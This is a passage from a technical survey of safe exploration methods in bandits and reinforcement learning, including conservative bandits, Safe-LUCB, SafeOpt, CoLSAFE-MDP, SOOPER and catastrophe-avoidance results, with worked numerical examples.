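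The learner can estimate the trusted policy's reward instead of being given it in advance. This raises a constant in the regret bound from 6 to 7 and made only a modest difference in simulations. Letting the rewards of the new actions change arbitrarily has a larger effect, raising the bound on the reward lost to safety from order KL/m to KL²/m². Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

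*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the constraint to decisions that depend on each user's situation. According to *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), simple changes to the surplus test and the choice of action can improve performance significantly.

A surplus lets safe periods offset harmful ones, as SaVeR's running balance does. After 100,000 trusted answers, the learner has a surplus of 4,000, enough to allow about 4,200 harmful answers in a row. The learner would normally drop such a harmful model long before giving that many. But if reports of harm take a week to arrive, the surplus rule alone would not stop it in time.

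### Staying within the limit in every round

An operator can rule out such bursts by requiring the policy's harm rate to be at most τ in every round. Suppose the operator can adjust the share of questions sent to a new model, and reward rises with that share. Under the earlier limit on ε, a model with an 8% harm rate could safely receive 57% of questions. But the learner has only an upper bound on that rate, so it has to use a smaller share and earns less reward than it safely could.

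The loss in reward ends sooner if the best share is well below the limit. Suppose the new model is expensive to run, so a share of 30% is best. The learner can use that share as soon as its upper bound falls to 14.3%, and after that the safety constraint no longer reduces reward. If the best share is exactly at the limit, the learner always stays slightly below it.

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, analyse this problem for actions described by several numbers, with reward and harm both linear functions of those numbers. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, first chooses actions at random from a small region that is safe whatever the unknown coefficients are. It then builds a confidence set for the coefficients and takes the action with the highest plausible reward among those that are safe for every member of the set.

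The right length for the random phase depends on the *slack*, the distance between the best safe action and the limit. If s is a known lower bound on the slack, a phase proportional to (ln T)/s² is long enough to ensure that the learner considers the best action, so halving s makes the phase four times as long. Regret is then of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, the same as without a safety constraint.

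If the slack is zero or unknown, the bound rises to order T^(2/3), for much the same reason as with forced exploration. A random phase of N rounds loses about N in reward, and the remaining error reduces reward by about 1/√N in each later round. The sum N + T/√N is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3). Amani and colleagues did not prove that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate. They also propose a variant that estimates the slack while it runs and stops exploring once it has enough data. In simulations with positive slack, this variant lost less reward than the version that assumes zero slack.

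Their learner never observes harm directly and has to infer it from the rewards. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar problem in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, but their learner observes harm after each action and has a trusted policy with margin m. Their method needs no slack at the best action, and its regret is of order √T/m + 1/m² for a fixed number of features.

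### Limiting actual outcomes instead of averages

Safe-LUCB constrains the expected harm of an action. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) explain in *Safety by Design* why this can be too weak for a drug dose. A higher dose raises the average toxicity and makes toxicity less predictable, so patients can suffer dangerous toxicity even when the average is acceptable.

Count an outcome as harmful if a patient's toxicity exceeds a limit ℓ. Suppose that toxicity is proportional to the dose and that a full dose causes an average toxicity of c, with random variation of size κ. The method keeps the harm rate of each decision at or below τ by choosing a dose, as a fraction of the maximum, of at most

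ℓ / (c + κ√(2 ln(1/τ))).

With ℓ = 0.4, c = 0.5 and κ = 0.2, a limit on average toxicity would allow 80% of the full dose. Average toxicity would then equal the limit, so about half of the patients would exceed it if the variation is symmetric. The formula allows 40% of the full dose for τ = 5% and 36% for τ = 1%. These doses are lower partly because the shape of the variation is unknown. If the operator knew that the variation followed a bell curve, the dose could be 48% for τ = 5%.

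The learner estimates c from each patient's features and uses the highest plausible value. It doesn't need a trusted policy, because a zero dose is always harmless in this model. For d features, the regret grows as (1 + 1/ℓ)d√T, ignoring logarithms and fixed constants.

This regret doesn't depend on τ, but it leaves out the reward lost to a stricter harm threshold, because Dragazis and Pacchiano compare the learner with the best policy that obeys the same threshold. In the example, the drop from 80% to 40% of the full dose halves the benefit of treatment but adds nothing to the regret. The other safe methods in this section also measure regret against a permitted policy, so to get the total loss, an operator has to add the reward that the threshold rules out.

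In Dragazis and Pacchiano's simulations of 10,000 rounds, toxicity exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds under their method. Under a method that limited only average toxicity, it did so in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on the limit. They also tried a variant of their method that gave a fixed, cautious dose half the time. It had comparable regret and needed less computation.

### Tasks with many steps

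In a task with many steps, an action can change the situations that follow, and the operator may want to limit the expected harm over a whole episode. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone that can briefly use a lot of power as long as it doesn't drain its battery, so a limit on every step would be needlessly strict.

The method combines optimism about reward with pessimism about harm. For each policy, the learner estimates the reward and the harm, along with the uncertainty in each estimate. It then tries the policy with the highest plausible reward among those whose highest plausible harm is within the limit.

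At the start, almost any policy might be unsafe, so the learner needs a trusted policy to run while it gathers data. As before, this policy must be strictly inside the limit. Let m be its margin, and let u be the uncertainty about the harm of the best safe policy. If that policy is exactly at the limit, the learner has to allow for harm of up to τ + u. A mixture that uses the best policy with probability w, and the trusted one otherwise, passes the pessimistic test if

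w(τ + u) + (1 − w)(τ − m) ≤ τ, or w ≤ m/(m + u).

The largest values of w are:

| Uncertainty u | Margin of 4 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 50% | 20% |
| 1 point | 80% | 50% |
| 0.25 points | 94% | 80% |

If the margin m is zero, w is zero at any level of uncertainty u, so the learner can never move towards the better policy. If the margin is cut to a quarter, the learner must also cut its uncertainty to a quarter to reach the same w. This takes 16 times as much data, because uncertainty shrinks as one over the square root of the data. When u is small compared with m, the loss per episode is roughly proportional to u/m, which adds up to a regret of order √T/m over T episodes.

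Kitamura and colleagues use such mixtures only in the proof. In the simpler bandit version, the algorithm runs the trusted policy whenever the uncertainty about that policy's harm exceeds half the margin, and otherwise runs the policy that passes the combined test. The operator already knows the trusted policy is safe, but the algorithm still has to observe it until policies close to it can pass. For a single trusted action and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 3,700 observations for a four-point margin and 60,000 for a one-point margin.

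For tasks with many steps, the algorithm puts a weight on avoiding harm and searches for a small weight at which the policy passes the pessimistic test. If even the largest weight fails, it runs the trusted policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs has an expected harm within the limit. The number of episodes that use the trusted policy is at most of order

d³H⁴ ln(TH/δ) / m²,

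where H is the number of steps in an episode and d is the number of features that describe a situation and an action. This number grows only logarithmically with T, so the share of episodes that use the trusted policy approaches zero.

The proof assumes that the effects of actions are linear in the known features. It also assumes that the learner already knows the rewards and harms of each step and learns only how actions change the situation, although Kitamura and colleagues call the extension to unknown rewards and harms straightforward. The regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸T)/m, plus a term of order 1/m². With five features (d), ten steps per episode (H) and a margin (m) of 0.4 harmful steps per episode, the first term doesn't fall below an average of one unit of reward per episode until about two trillion episodes (T), even if the hidden constants are 1. The result shows that a learner can avoid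 violations while its regret grows as √T, but it isn't useful for predicting the loss in a real deployment.

### A random choice between the trusted policy and a new one

Li and colleagues, whose learner also starts from a strictly safe policy, do run mixtures. Before each episode, their algorithm picks a candidate policy that could be safe if harm is as low as the data allow. It then calculates the highest plausible harm of the candidate, h⁺. If h⁺ is above τ, it runs the candidate with probability

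(τ − h₀) / (h⁺ − h₀)

and the trusted policy, whose harm is h₀, otherwise. This is the earlier limit on ε for a new model, recalculated before every episode. For a limit on a single step with h₀ = 1% and τ = 5%, it starts at 4%.

Li and colleagues call this zero constraint violation, but the limit applies to the average over the random choice. In the first episode, the system has a 4% chance of running an untested random policy throughout. If that policy is harmful, everyone affected by the episode faces its full harm rate. An operator who has promised to keep every episode within the limit, whatever the random choice, could not use this method.

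The algorithm balances several objectives, such as speed and energy use, according to weights that the operator sets. For fixed numbers of steps, situations and actions, the policy it returns falls short of the best safe one by an amount of order 1/(m²√T). For a limit on a single step, reducing the margin from four points to one raises 1/m² from 625 to 10,000, a factor of 16. Because the shortfall shrinks as 1/√T, guaranteeing the same shortfall then takes 256 times as many episodes. The bound on the expected number of trusted episodes grows like √T, whereas the bound in Kitamura and colleagues' result grows only logarithmically. A second version explores before the operator has chosen any weights, so one set of data can serve every later choice. Its bound is larger by a factor of about H√S, where S is the number of situations.

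Calculating the candidate's probability requires the trusted policy's harm, h₀. If the operator doesn't know h₀, the learner first runs the trusted policy until its average harm is clearly below the limit. For a limit on one step, a four-point margin, a million episodes and δ = 5%, the paper's bound on this phase is about 91,000 episodes. For a one-point margin, the bound is 1.46 million episodes, more than the whole run, so the guarantee doesn't apply. If the operator has no trusted policy, the search for one can violate the limit in every episode, and only the policies run after the search are safe.

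### Allowing a small violation or none

Allowing harm to slightly exceed the threshold may greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose we want a policy whose reward is within ε of the best safe policy's. If harm may also exceed the threshold by ε, estimates with an error of about ε are good enough, and the data needed are proportional to 1/ε².

Without any violation, the learner can correct for the uncertainty u by mixing in the trusted policy with probability u/(m + u). Let G be the reward advantage of the best safe policy over the trusted one. The mixture loses about Gu/m, so u has to shrink to about am/G. The data needed are therefore greater by a factor of about

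(G/m)².

If the best policy earns 0.2 more per answer than the trusted one, the factor is 25 for a four-point margin and 400 for a one-point margin. If G is no larger than m, avoiding violations takes little extra data. This calculation applies to one way of removing violations, and other methods may need less data.

The gap is even larger between the published bounds for tasks with many steps. Kitamura and colleagues compare their algorithm with an earlier one whose total violation may grow like √T. The new algorithm's regret bound is larger by a factor of dH²/m, or 1,250 for the earlier example with five features and ten steps. Reaching the same average loss would take about 1.6 million times as many episodes. Some of this gap may come from the proofs or the choice of algorithm, since the earlier method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps and the new one's does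 not. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether a method with no violations can avoid the factor of 1/m on √T.

Some extra regret is unavoidable. For bandits that must be safe in every round, a known lower bound on regret is of order max(√(KT), 1/m²), where K is the number of actions, T the number of rounds and m the safety margin. The lower bound for a cumulative constraint has K/m in place of 1/m². For a fixed number of actions, cutting the margin from four points to one therefore multiplies the safety term by 16 when every round must be safe, but only by 4 when the learner can build up a surplus.

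The following table compares the methods. It leaves out constants and logarithms. For tasks with many steps, the reward losses also leave out factors for the number of steps, situations and features.

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Price in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced exploration, Wang and colleagues | Linear rewards, varied situations, fixed budgets | Recorded use of each resource never exceeds its budget | Regret of K^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
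| Surplus rule, Wu and colleagues | A trusted action with margin m, stable average rewards | Expected total reward stays above the minimum at every moment | Regret of √(KT) + K/m |
| Safe-LUCB, Amani and colleagues | Linear reward and harm, a small region known to be safe | Expected harm within the limit in every round | Regret of √T with known slack, otherwise T^(2/3) |
| Limit on actual toxicity, Dragazis and Pacchiano | Known dose response, harmless zero dose | Harm rate of each decision at most τ | Regret of d√T, plus the benefit lost through lower doses |
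| Optimism and pessimism, Kitamura and colleagues | Linear effects, a trusted policy with known margin m | Expected harm within the limit in every episode | Regret of √T/m + 1/m² |
| Random choice of policy, Li and colleagues | Finitely many situations, a trusted policy with known harm | Expected harm within the limit, averaged over the random choice | Final policy within 1/(m²√T) of the best |
| The same without a trusted policy, Li and colleagues | Some strictly safe policy exists | Total violation limited during the search, none afterwards | As above, plus the length of the search |

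## Exploring only where safety can be inferred

Safe-LUCB, from the previous section, can estimate the harm of an action it has never taken because it assumes that harm is a linear function of the action's features. The weaker assumption that similar actions have similar effects is often enough. The learner then takes an untried action only after inferring from the results of similar actions that it is safe. Unlike a cap on probability ratios, this approach allows actions that the trusted policy never takes.

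### How the certified set grows and where it stops

Suppose the settings of a machine lie along a line. Each setting has a safety score, higher scores are safer, and the limit is 0.5. The operator knows that the score changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance. This maximum rate of change is the *Lipschitz constant*, L. If measurements show that the score at position 0 is at least 0.8, the score x units away is at least 0.8 − 0.1x, so every setting within three units is safe. More generally, a setting whose score is at least l certifies all settings within a distance of

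(l − limit) / L.

The learner can now move to position 3, measure the score there and apply the rule again. The table assumes that the true score is 0.85 at position 0 and falls by 0.05 per unit, and that measurement error always puts the lower bound 0.05 below the true score:

| Position measured | Lower bound on the score | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.575 | 5.25 |
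| 5.25 | 0.5375 | 5.625 |

Each round covers half the remaining distance to position 6, where the lower bound reaches 0.5. The settings between 6 and 7 are also safe, but the learner can certify them only by measuring more precisely.

With only one adjustable parameter, the rule can never jump over an unsafe setting. If a setting scores below 0.5, any setting u units away scores below 0.5 + 0.1u, so it can only certify settings less than u units from itself. The learner therefore can't reach a much better setting on the far side. With two or more adjustable parameters, the learner can go around an unsafe region if a chain of certified settings leads past it.

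The operator also has to get L right. If the score can really change by 0.2 per unit, position 3 might score only 0.2 even though the rule certified it. An operator who guards against this by assuming 0.3 can certify only one unit at first.

The score can be one minus the harm rate, but progress is slow. Suppose a clinic uses a dose with a 1% harm rate, the threshold is 5%, and each extra milligram adds at most one percentage point. The clinic can immediately certify doses up to 4 mg higher. To go further, it has to measure the harm rate at a new dose. If that rate is 2%, measuring it to within one percentage point takes about 1,400 patients under Bernstein's inequality. The approach works better for physical quantities such as the slope of the ground, where a few readings are informative.

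SafeOpt, a popular algorithm of this kind, dates from 2015. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reports that engineers have used it to tune controllers and deep brain stimulation. SafeOpt predicts the score with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every setting. It considers the certified settings that might be the best and those that might help to certify new ones, called *expanders*, and tries whichever has the most uncertain score.

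SafeOpt's guarantee requires a known limit on how complex the score function is, which is very hard to establish in practice. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation used rough uncertainty bounds instead and so lost the guarantee. Their variant, LoSBO, relies on the Lipschitz constant for safety instead of the complexity limit. In their simulations, it was safe and found better settings than existing methods on several classes of functions.

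SafeOpt can also waste effort because, as *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes, it expands the certified set in every direction, including those already known to be worse. The paper proposes a method that expands the set only towards settings that could be the best.

### Why the agent needs a way back

SafeOpt can jump to any certified setting, but a robot has to travel, and it can get stuck in a place that is itself harmless. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of skiers who avoid a slope into a valley with no lift back up. Their safety condition is that the agent can get home. The agent explores until a recall at a random time and then switches to a return policy. An exploration policy is acceptable if there is a return policy for which

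P(the agent gets home after the recall) ≥ r,

where the operator chooses r. The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings.

A list of safe states and actions cannot replace this condition, because the risk depends on how often the agent visits those states and takes those actions. If an action has a 10% chance of breaking the robot, the robot has a 90% chance of getting home after taking it once but only 35% after taking it ten times.

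Averaging over the possible environments can also make exploration look safer than it is. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average model, each push opens the gate half the time, so ten pushes almost always succeed. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being locked out permanently. The existence of a way back is also not enough if the agent doesn't know which of two paths it is and can't recover from choosing the wrong one.

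Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it sometimes makes the agent more cautious than necessary. In one of their examples, the agent has an 80% chance of being able to return from a move, but it makes the move only if r is 60% or lower.

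They tested the method on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees. The table shows how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy:

| Required chance of return, r | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
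| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without the condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A condition based on the average model did just as badly, even at 98%.

A system with momentum may be within every limit now but unable to avoid breaking one later, like a car moving towards a wall too fast to stop. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore distinguishes the *safe set*, which contains the states that meet the limits now, from a policy's *feasible set*, which contains the states from which the policy will keep meeting them.

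### A complete algorithm

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, by Murali, Deka and Baumann, combines the smoothness rule with a way back. The agent moves around a map with finitely many states. It knows where each action leads, but has to learn the safety and reward of each state from noisy measurements. The algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, works as follows:

1. It estimates each state's safety score by averaging the measurements within a radius λ, and computes upper and lower confidence bounds.
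2. It certifies a state if the smoothness rule shows that the state is safe, the agent can reach it in one move from the certified set, and there is a way back through states that pass the same rule.
3. It looks for certified states from which one move leads to a state that might be safe but has no certificate yet. The agent travels to the most uncertain of these, using only certified states, and takes a measurement. If there are none, it goes to the most uncertain certified state.
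4. It repeats these steps until every confidence interval in the certified set is narrow enough. The agent then pursues reward without leaving the set.

The safety proof is by induction. The starting states are safe by assumption. Suppose that all the states certified so far are safe and that the confidence bounds are correct. If a certified state s′ is used to certify a new state s, then

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L · distance ≥ l(s′) − L · distance ≥ limit,

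where g is the true score and l is its lower bound. The new state is therefore safe too. All the bounds are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, because the algorithm divides δ among the states and between the safety and reward estimates.

If the algorithm weights all n measurements within the radius equally, the estimate is off by at most

Lλ + σ · √(1 + n)/n · √(2 ln(2S√(1 + n)/δ)),

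where σ is the size of the noise and S is the number of states. In the paper's grid experiment, L was 0.08, λ was 1, σ was 0.04, δ was 5% and there were 400 states. The error bound is then 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It can never fall below 0.08, since the averaged measurements come from different places. A state can therefore help to certify a neighbour only if its estimated score exceeds the limit by at least 0.08 plus the largest possible drop between the two.

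Murali and colleagues prove that exploration ends after at most D · S · N moves, where D is the longest trip the agent may have to make within the certified set, S is the number of states, and N is the number of measurements needed near each state. For a 20-by-20 grid with trips of up to 38 moves and 100 measurements per state, the limit is about 1.5 million moves. Exploration usually ends much sooner, because one measurement informs the estimates for several states.

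CoLSAFE-MDP's main advantage is speed. A new measurement changes only the averages within its radius, so an update takes the same time however long the agent has been exploring. With a Gaussian process, ten times as many measurements take about 1,000 times as long to process. But CoLSAFE-MDP enlarges the certified set more conservatively and needs more measurements.

In a test on Martian terrain, slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe and made up a sixth of the map. CoLSAFE-MDP took 0.79 seconds of computing and had no violations, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and had one. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for the other method, but the map was a 40-by-40 grid with 1,600 cells. The larger figure cannot be a count of distinct cells, which casts doubt on the claim that CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many safe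 states.

### Handing over to a cautious policy

Listing certified states is impractical for a robot with many joints or a camera. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead predict the cost of the rest of the episode. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on old data, that keeps the expected cost of an episode within a budget d. It also learns a model of how actions change the situation. Before each action, SOOPER calculates

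cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost.

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy to the end of the episode. It is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the total is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over for the rest of the episode. With a budget of 10, an episode might go like this:

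| Step | Cost so far | Pessimistic future cost | Total | Policy that acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | Exploring |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | Exploring |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 11 | Cautious, until the end |

The handover at step 3 comes early enough to keep the expected cost within the budget. The total of 11 is a forecast for the proposed action, which the agent does not take. The total of 9 at step 2 already included the expected cost of handing over immediately afterwards.

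With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode of learning, but the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed it. The guarantee also discounts later costs. If the discount is 1% per step, a harm 100 steps into the episode counts only 37% as much as an immediate one.

The exploring policy trains inside the learned model and gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations. A simulated episode ends when a handover would occur, and the policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still earn. It therefore learns to avoid handovers whenever it can safely earn more. As the model improves, the penalty for uncertainty shrinks and the cautious policy takes over less often. Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the reward lost while learning. When they removed the early endings from the simulation, the agent's harm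 stayed high in two tasks.

SOOPER started five simulated tasks with cautious policies trained with slightly wrong physics. It stayed within the budget on all five and got at least as much reward as any other method that did so. It was then trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the budget throughout. In another simulated task, a fallback that only braked was also safe, but the robot learned more slowly with it.

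The proof requires the cautious policy to be safe in every environment consistent with the initial model. It also requires known Lipschitz constants and a *calibrated* model, meaning one whose uncertainty range contains the truth. The experiments used a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. If all the networks are wrong in the same way, they will agree, and SOOPER will not detect the need for caution.

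*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead handles uncertainty by drawing a finite set of possible models and requiring the policy to be safe in all of them. Both methods learn over repeated episodes, but some robots cannot always return to a starting position. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues) proves safety for an agent that learns continuously without resets, and demonstrates the method on car racing and drone flight.

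### Keeping a margin while learning from human feedback

In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the fact that a small change in a language model's parameters can change its average harmlessness only slightly. They rely on the distance between parameter settings because there is no obvious distance between two of the model's answers. Their method, ZO-LBPG, learns from human judgements and has to try out slightly altered versions of the policy to see which changes help. These trial policies must also meet the safety constraints.

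The method maximises

helpfulness + η Σ log(margin),

where the sum runs over the constraints and η is a small positive number. This is a *log barrier*. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the objective pushes the policy away from the constraint. The push is proportional to η/margin, which makes it ten times as strong at a margin of 0.01 as at 0.1. Each round of training has three steps:

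1. People judge whether answers from the current policy are acceptable. The method estimates each margin from their judgements and uses the lower confidence bound.
2. The method alters the parameters slightly in many random directions. People compare answers from the altered and current policies, which reveals the directions that improve helpfulness or harmlessness.
3. The method updates the parameters, with a step short enough that no margin loses more than half of its value.

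With high probability, every policy the method adopts has a margin of at least cη and every trial policy has a margin of at least cη/2, where c is constant throughout training. By the paper's formula, c is at most 0.083 with one constraint and about 0.00001 with three. In a simulation with three constraints, the smallest margin of any trial policy was 0.048, so the method stayed much further from the limits than the proof guarantees. A primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty on harm, broke the constraints in about two-thirds of its updates.

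The second experiment trained eight parameters attached to a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with simulated human judges:

| Method | Helpfulness at the end (start: 2.39) | Policies over the limit | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 2.74 | 0% | +0.025 |
| Primal-dual | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |

ZO-LBPG gave up about a third of the improvement in helpfulness. It also needs many judgements. The language-model experiment used 256 simulated judges per question, or about 157 million judgements over 300 rounds. In theory, halving the acceptable loss in helpfulness multiplies the number of judgements needed by about 256.

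### What the starting point leaves out of reach

All these methods need a safe starting point, which can determine the best result they can achieve. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) proves that an agent sampling near the edge of the certified set can find, in finite time and up to a chosen tolerance, everything it can safely reach and return from. This guarantee does not cover good options beyond an unsafe region. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore aims only for the best setting that is safely reachable from the start.

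A larger starting set can help. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) notes that SafeOpt and similar methods can start from a safe set of any size, but are not guaranteed to expand it far enough to include the best setting. The paper's method avoids this problem by requiring a richer starting set. With linear constraints, it needs a number of starting points proportional to the number of adjustable parameters. For the machine on a line, one known safe setting on the far side of the unsafe region would be enough to start exploring there.

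### An exploration floor inside the certified set

A fixed exploration floor over all actions would break the guarantee of a method like CoLSAFE-MDP. Suppose the agent is at the edge of its certified set, where one of its actions leads to an uncertified state, and each action has a floor of 1%. After six visits to such states, the chance of having left the certified set is 5.9%, which exceeds a δ of 5%. As with the rare disasters discussed earlier, lowering the floor only increases the number of visits before the guarantee fails.

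The floor must therefore be limited to actions that keep the agent inside the certified set. If three of the five actions do so, the agent can take each of them at least 10% of the time and still choose its preferred one 80% of the time. Every state these random moves reach is certified and so has a way back. The operator can raise an action's minimum from zero to 10% as soon as the action is certified. CoLSAFE-MDP chooses its actions without randomness, so an operator who wants a floor has to add one.

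SOOPER and ZO-LBPG limit average harm, so a small floor over all actions could in principle fit within their margins, though the earlier limit on ε for an unknown action would still apply. In SOOPER, however, a forced action could bypass the cost check that the proof depends on, so the floor would have to cover only actions that pass the check. It would also stop applying after a handover.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) builds the restriction into the learning rule. Some common methods encourage exploration by pulling the learned policy towards equal probabilities for all actions. Lim and colleagues instead pull it towards a random policy that stays within a safe set. The random policy doesn't have to perform well, but the method assumes it is safe. When they trained the random policy by imitating safe records, it could still give some probability to unsafe behaviour,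 so they used it only to learn from existing records and did not let it act.

With a restricted floor, the operator can use importance weights to estimate the harm rate of any candidate policy that takes only certified actions. If a candidate takes other actions, the operator has to rely on the smoothness rule or the model.

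## Harms too severe to learn about by trial

If one kind of answer could cause a disaster that the operator will not accept even once, the operator cannot rely on counting outcomes to show that the assistant is safe enough. To establish with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million per answer, the operator needs about three million answers without a disaster. If the risk is one in a million, there is a 95% chance of a disaster during those answers. Any test that only counts disasters can reject a dangerous policy only after the policy has caused one, so a test with a 95% chance of rejecting the policy also has at least a 95% chance of a disaster during the test.

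In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) study a learner that permanently drops an action after its first harmful outcome. The learner tries each remaining action with at least a minimum probability, so it eventually finds every harmful action, and it never drops a harmless one. An action with harm rate h is used 1/h times on average before it is dropped. Three actions with harm rates of 50%, 10% and 1% would be used about 112 times in total, and each would do harm once. Castellano and colleagues regard these harms as unavoidable for a learner that starts without a model of its surroundings. They may be acceptable when they are as minor as a blown fuse, but not when they are deaths.

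### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

An operator might try to avoid disaster by exploring less over time. A constant exploration floor makes a disaster almost certain in the long run, as shown earlier. But a floor of 1/t² at step t allows fewer than two tries on average, however long the run lasts. If each try has a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the total risk is below 0.02%.

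Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show what such an agent has to give up. They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best possible in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The standard is lenient in one respect, because it judges the agent only from its present position. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if nothing in the trap would improve its reward. Even so, the standard forces the agent to take every risk:

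1. Suppose that an opportunity to try some course of action keeps recurring, but the agent takes it only a finite number of times.
2. Imagine a second environment that has been identical so far, but where one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments.
3. An agent that never makes this try falls short of the best possible reward in the second environment. To be asymptotically optimal, it must therefore keep trying every course of action forever.
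4. If one course of action has at least a fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, endless repetition makes destruction certain.

With probability 1, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action to be unable to destroy itself.

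The theorem assumes that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum, since an agent with nothing left to gain could stop exploring. It also assumes that opportunities for the agent to be destroyed keep recurring in recognisable situations and do not become ever less likely to destroy it. A weaker version of the theorem covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

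The result does not establish when the disaster would occur, which could be long after any real system has stopped running. Few operators need a system that would become optimal in every computable environment. The theorem is therefore mainly a reason to choose a different goal. One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, accepting that he might be missing a large benefit.

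An agent that weighs the expected gain from each experiment can make the same choice. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until an unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% chance that the change never happens. Future rewards count 10% less with each step. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a try at step 100 fails, another try is worth at most 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stops trying and would never discover a change that came at step 101.

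An agent that gives up optimality still does not know which risks to avoid. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, and that an agent that learns only by trying actions cannot predict which. It needs information from another source.

### Inspecting trials before they can do harm

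Inspection can provide this information if it reveals the risk of an action without letting the action take effect. One model of "bandits with catastrophes" builds on an idea of the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1 and a risk r of catastrophe, and its net payoff is

reward − r/τ.

Here τ is the operator's risk tolerance, which might be as low as 10⁻²⁰. A risk of τ cancels the largest possible reward. Rewards and risks can change at every step, even in response to the learner's strategy, but at least one action never carries risk.

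At each step, the learner picks an action and an inspection probability. If the step becomes an inspected trial, the learner sees the action's reward and risk, but the action has no effect and earns nothing. Otherwise the action goes live, and the learner gets the payoff without observing it. The inspection probability is

min(1, max(q, â)),

where q is a base inspection rate and â is an estimate of the ideal rate for this action, a = min(1, r/(zτ)). The number z sets the highest risk that can go live. If an action's risk is zτ or more, its ideal rate is 100%, so the learner always inspects it.

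The learner must receive the estimates from outside. Each estimate must be at least the ideal rate, and their total can be at most H times the total of the ideal rates. Suppose H is 10 and 100 steps are too risky to go live, while the rest carry no risk. The estimates must then require inspection at all 100 risky steps and can add the equivalent of at most 900 unnecessary inspections.

An ordinary bandit algorithm would perform terribly here, because its regret grows with the range of the payoffs, and a single payoff can be as low as −1/τ, or −10²⁰. The learner therefore trains on a score that caps the penalty for risk at z:

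reward − min(r/τ, z).

The cap changes the score only for actions with a risk above zτ, which are never deployed. The learner can ignore how far below −z they score, so the regret bound does not depend on τ.

The bound grows as T^(5/6) over T steps. The learner sees scores only on inspected steps and weights them as in random checks, so the weighted scores have a range of about z/q. For a fixed number of actions, the regret of the standard algorithm, Exp3, is then of order (z/q)√T. Because one action is always free of risk, a learner with low regret cannot collect large penalties, so risk requires at most order T/z inspections. The base rate adds another qT inspections. Setting z = T^(1/6) and q = T^(−1/6) makes all three quantities of order T^(5/6).

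As a share of all steps, regret and inspections therefore approach zero, but slowly. The last column of this table gives the main learning term of the regret bound for ten actions:

| Steps T | Base inspection rate q | Highest live risk if τ = 10⁻²⁰ | Regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|
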